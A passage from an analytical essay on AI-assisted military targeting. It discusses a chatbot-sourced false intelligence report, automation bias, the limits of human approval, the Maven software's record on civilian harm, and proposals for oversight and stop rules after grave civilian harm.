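Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. This is plausible, but the evidence does not show whether the analyst had any sign that the chatbot's answer was wrong. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, a former Air Force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, points out that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources. She thinks AI makes it much easier for them to feel confident while knowing less about where the information came from.

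The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. The report's familiar format apparently made it look like ordinary intelligence work to the commanders who read it. They could not discount the claim if they did not know that it came from a chatbot. A handler who knew how the chatbot usually behaved might have doubted its answer, but her knowledge would have protected only the people she warned. A note in the report marking which conclusions came from AI would have warned every reader.

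A supervisor could have caught the false report by checking the original intelligence before the aircraft took off. Officials did eventually check it, so human review worked in this case, though very late. Ships are slow, so the military could presumably have waited a few hours. Nobody outside the military knows how many other false reports went unnoticed.

### Can approval protect civilians?

Keating argues that keeping a human in the loop is a false comfort, because people may defer to the system they are supposed to check. He contrasts this with the example people tend to have in mind, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a computer's warning of an American missile attack was false. Petrov had one alarm to consider, whereas Central Command had to approve a thousand targets.

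Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat whom O'Connor interviewed, puts more weight on the very short time operators have to review the intelligence for each target, which he says makes mistakes inevitable. He adds that software now combines so much of the intelligence that a single design flaw can affect many recommendations. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September also warned that human approval may not be enough.

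The critics seem to object to counting human approval as a safeguard without asking what the approver can see and whether she has time to look. None of this implies that removing the human would be safer. If nobody had reviewed the intelligence about the Chinese ship, the boarding would presumably have gone ahead.

Those who expect AI to reduce civilian harm want it to do more of the work of checking targets. Albergotti suggests that a deeper analysis of satellite images, or a simple web search, could have saved the school. Some targeting experts cited by The Decoder want software to compare targets automatically with services such as Google Maps, and people to investigate any mismatch. Here the software flags reasons not to attack, so a person who defers to it too readily is more likely to spare a legitimate target than to bomb a school.

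In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, an American officer, describes his own mistake. During a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm the enemy's position. He authorised them to fire, and two American soldiers were wounded. He thinks software that combined sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he still wants a person to make the decision. Such software would have helped only if one of his sources had contained a sign of the mistake.

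So far, little evidence supports the hope that AI reduces harm. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) finds that civilian harm in Somalia increased after Maven's image recognition arrived there in December 2017, and no evidence that the software reduced it. This does not prove that Maven caused the increase, because other things may have changed at the same time and the number of American strikes that used its algorithms is secret.

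Shabibi also describes an attack in Syria in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in helicopters. They killed two men and maimed a third, who said that they were farm workers on their way home. The American military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander mistook it for a threat.

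Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which have had some horrific accidents but, he says, far fewer fatal ones than human drivers. The comparison would be more convincing if armies published similar figures. Car companies can count crashes per mile, but an army would have to investigate what its strikes hit, including strikes that nobody complained about, and compare the results with and without the software.

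Larry Lewis, who advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the result afterwards, regardless of whether a person or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies existing procedures can make those mistakes faster. He says militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm, so companies do not build them. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) adds a legal reason to check beforehand. The law of war requires all feasible precautions, and *Iran* considers the use of outdated intelligence at Minab a failure to take them.

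Summers accepts that armed forces cannot target at machine speed and keep their present form of oversight. He would redesign the oversight and have governments agree in advance which judgments must remain human. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise, since a lawful strike may still turn an ally or a local community against the force that carried it out. Software can check a building against a map, but Summers thinks no fixed rule determines whether a strike is wise.

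*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* calls for a different kind of limit. The Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. A complete halt would give an enemy time to recover, and might give it a reason to fake civilian deaths. A narrower rule could suspend only strikes that share the suspected fault. After Minab, such a rule would have suspended strikes on fixed sites with old images, while attacks on missile launchers under live drone surveillance could have continued.
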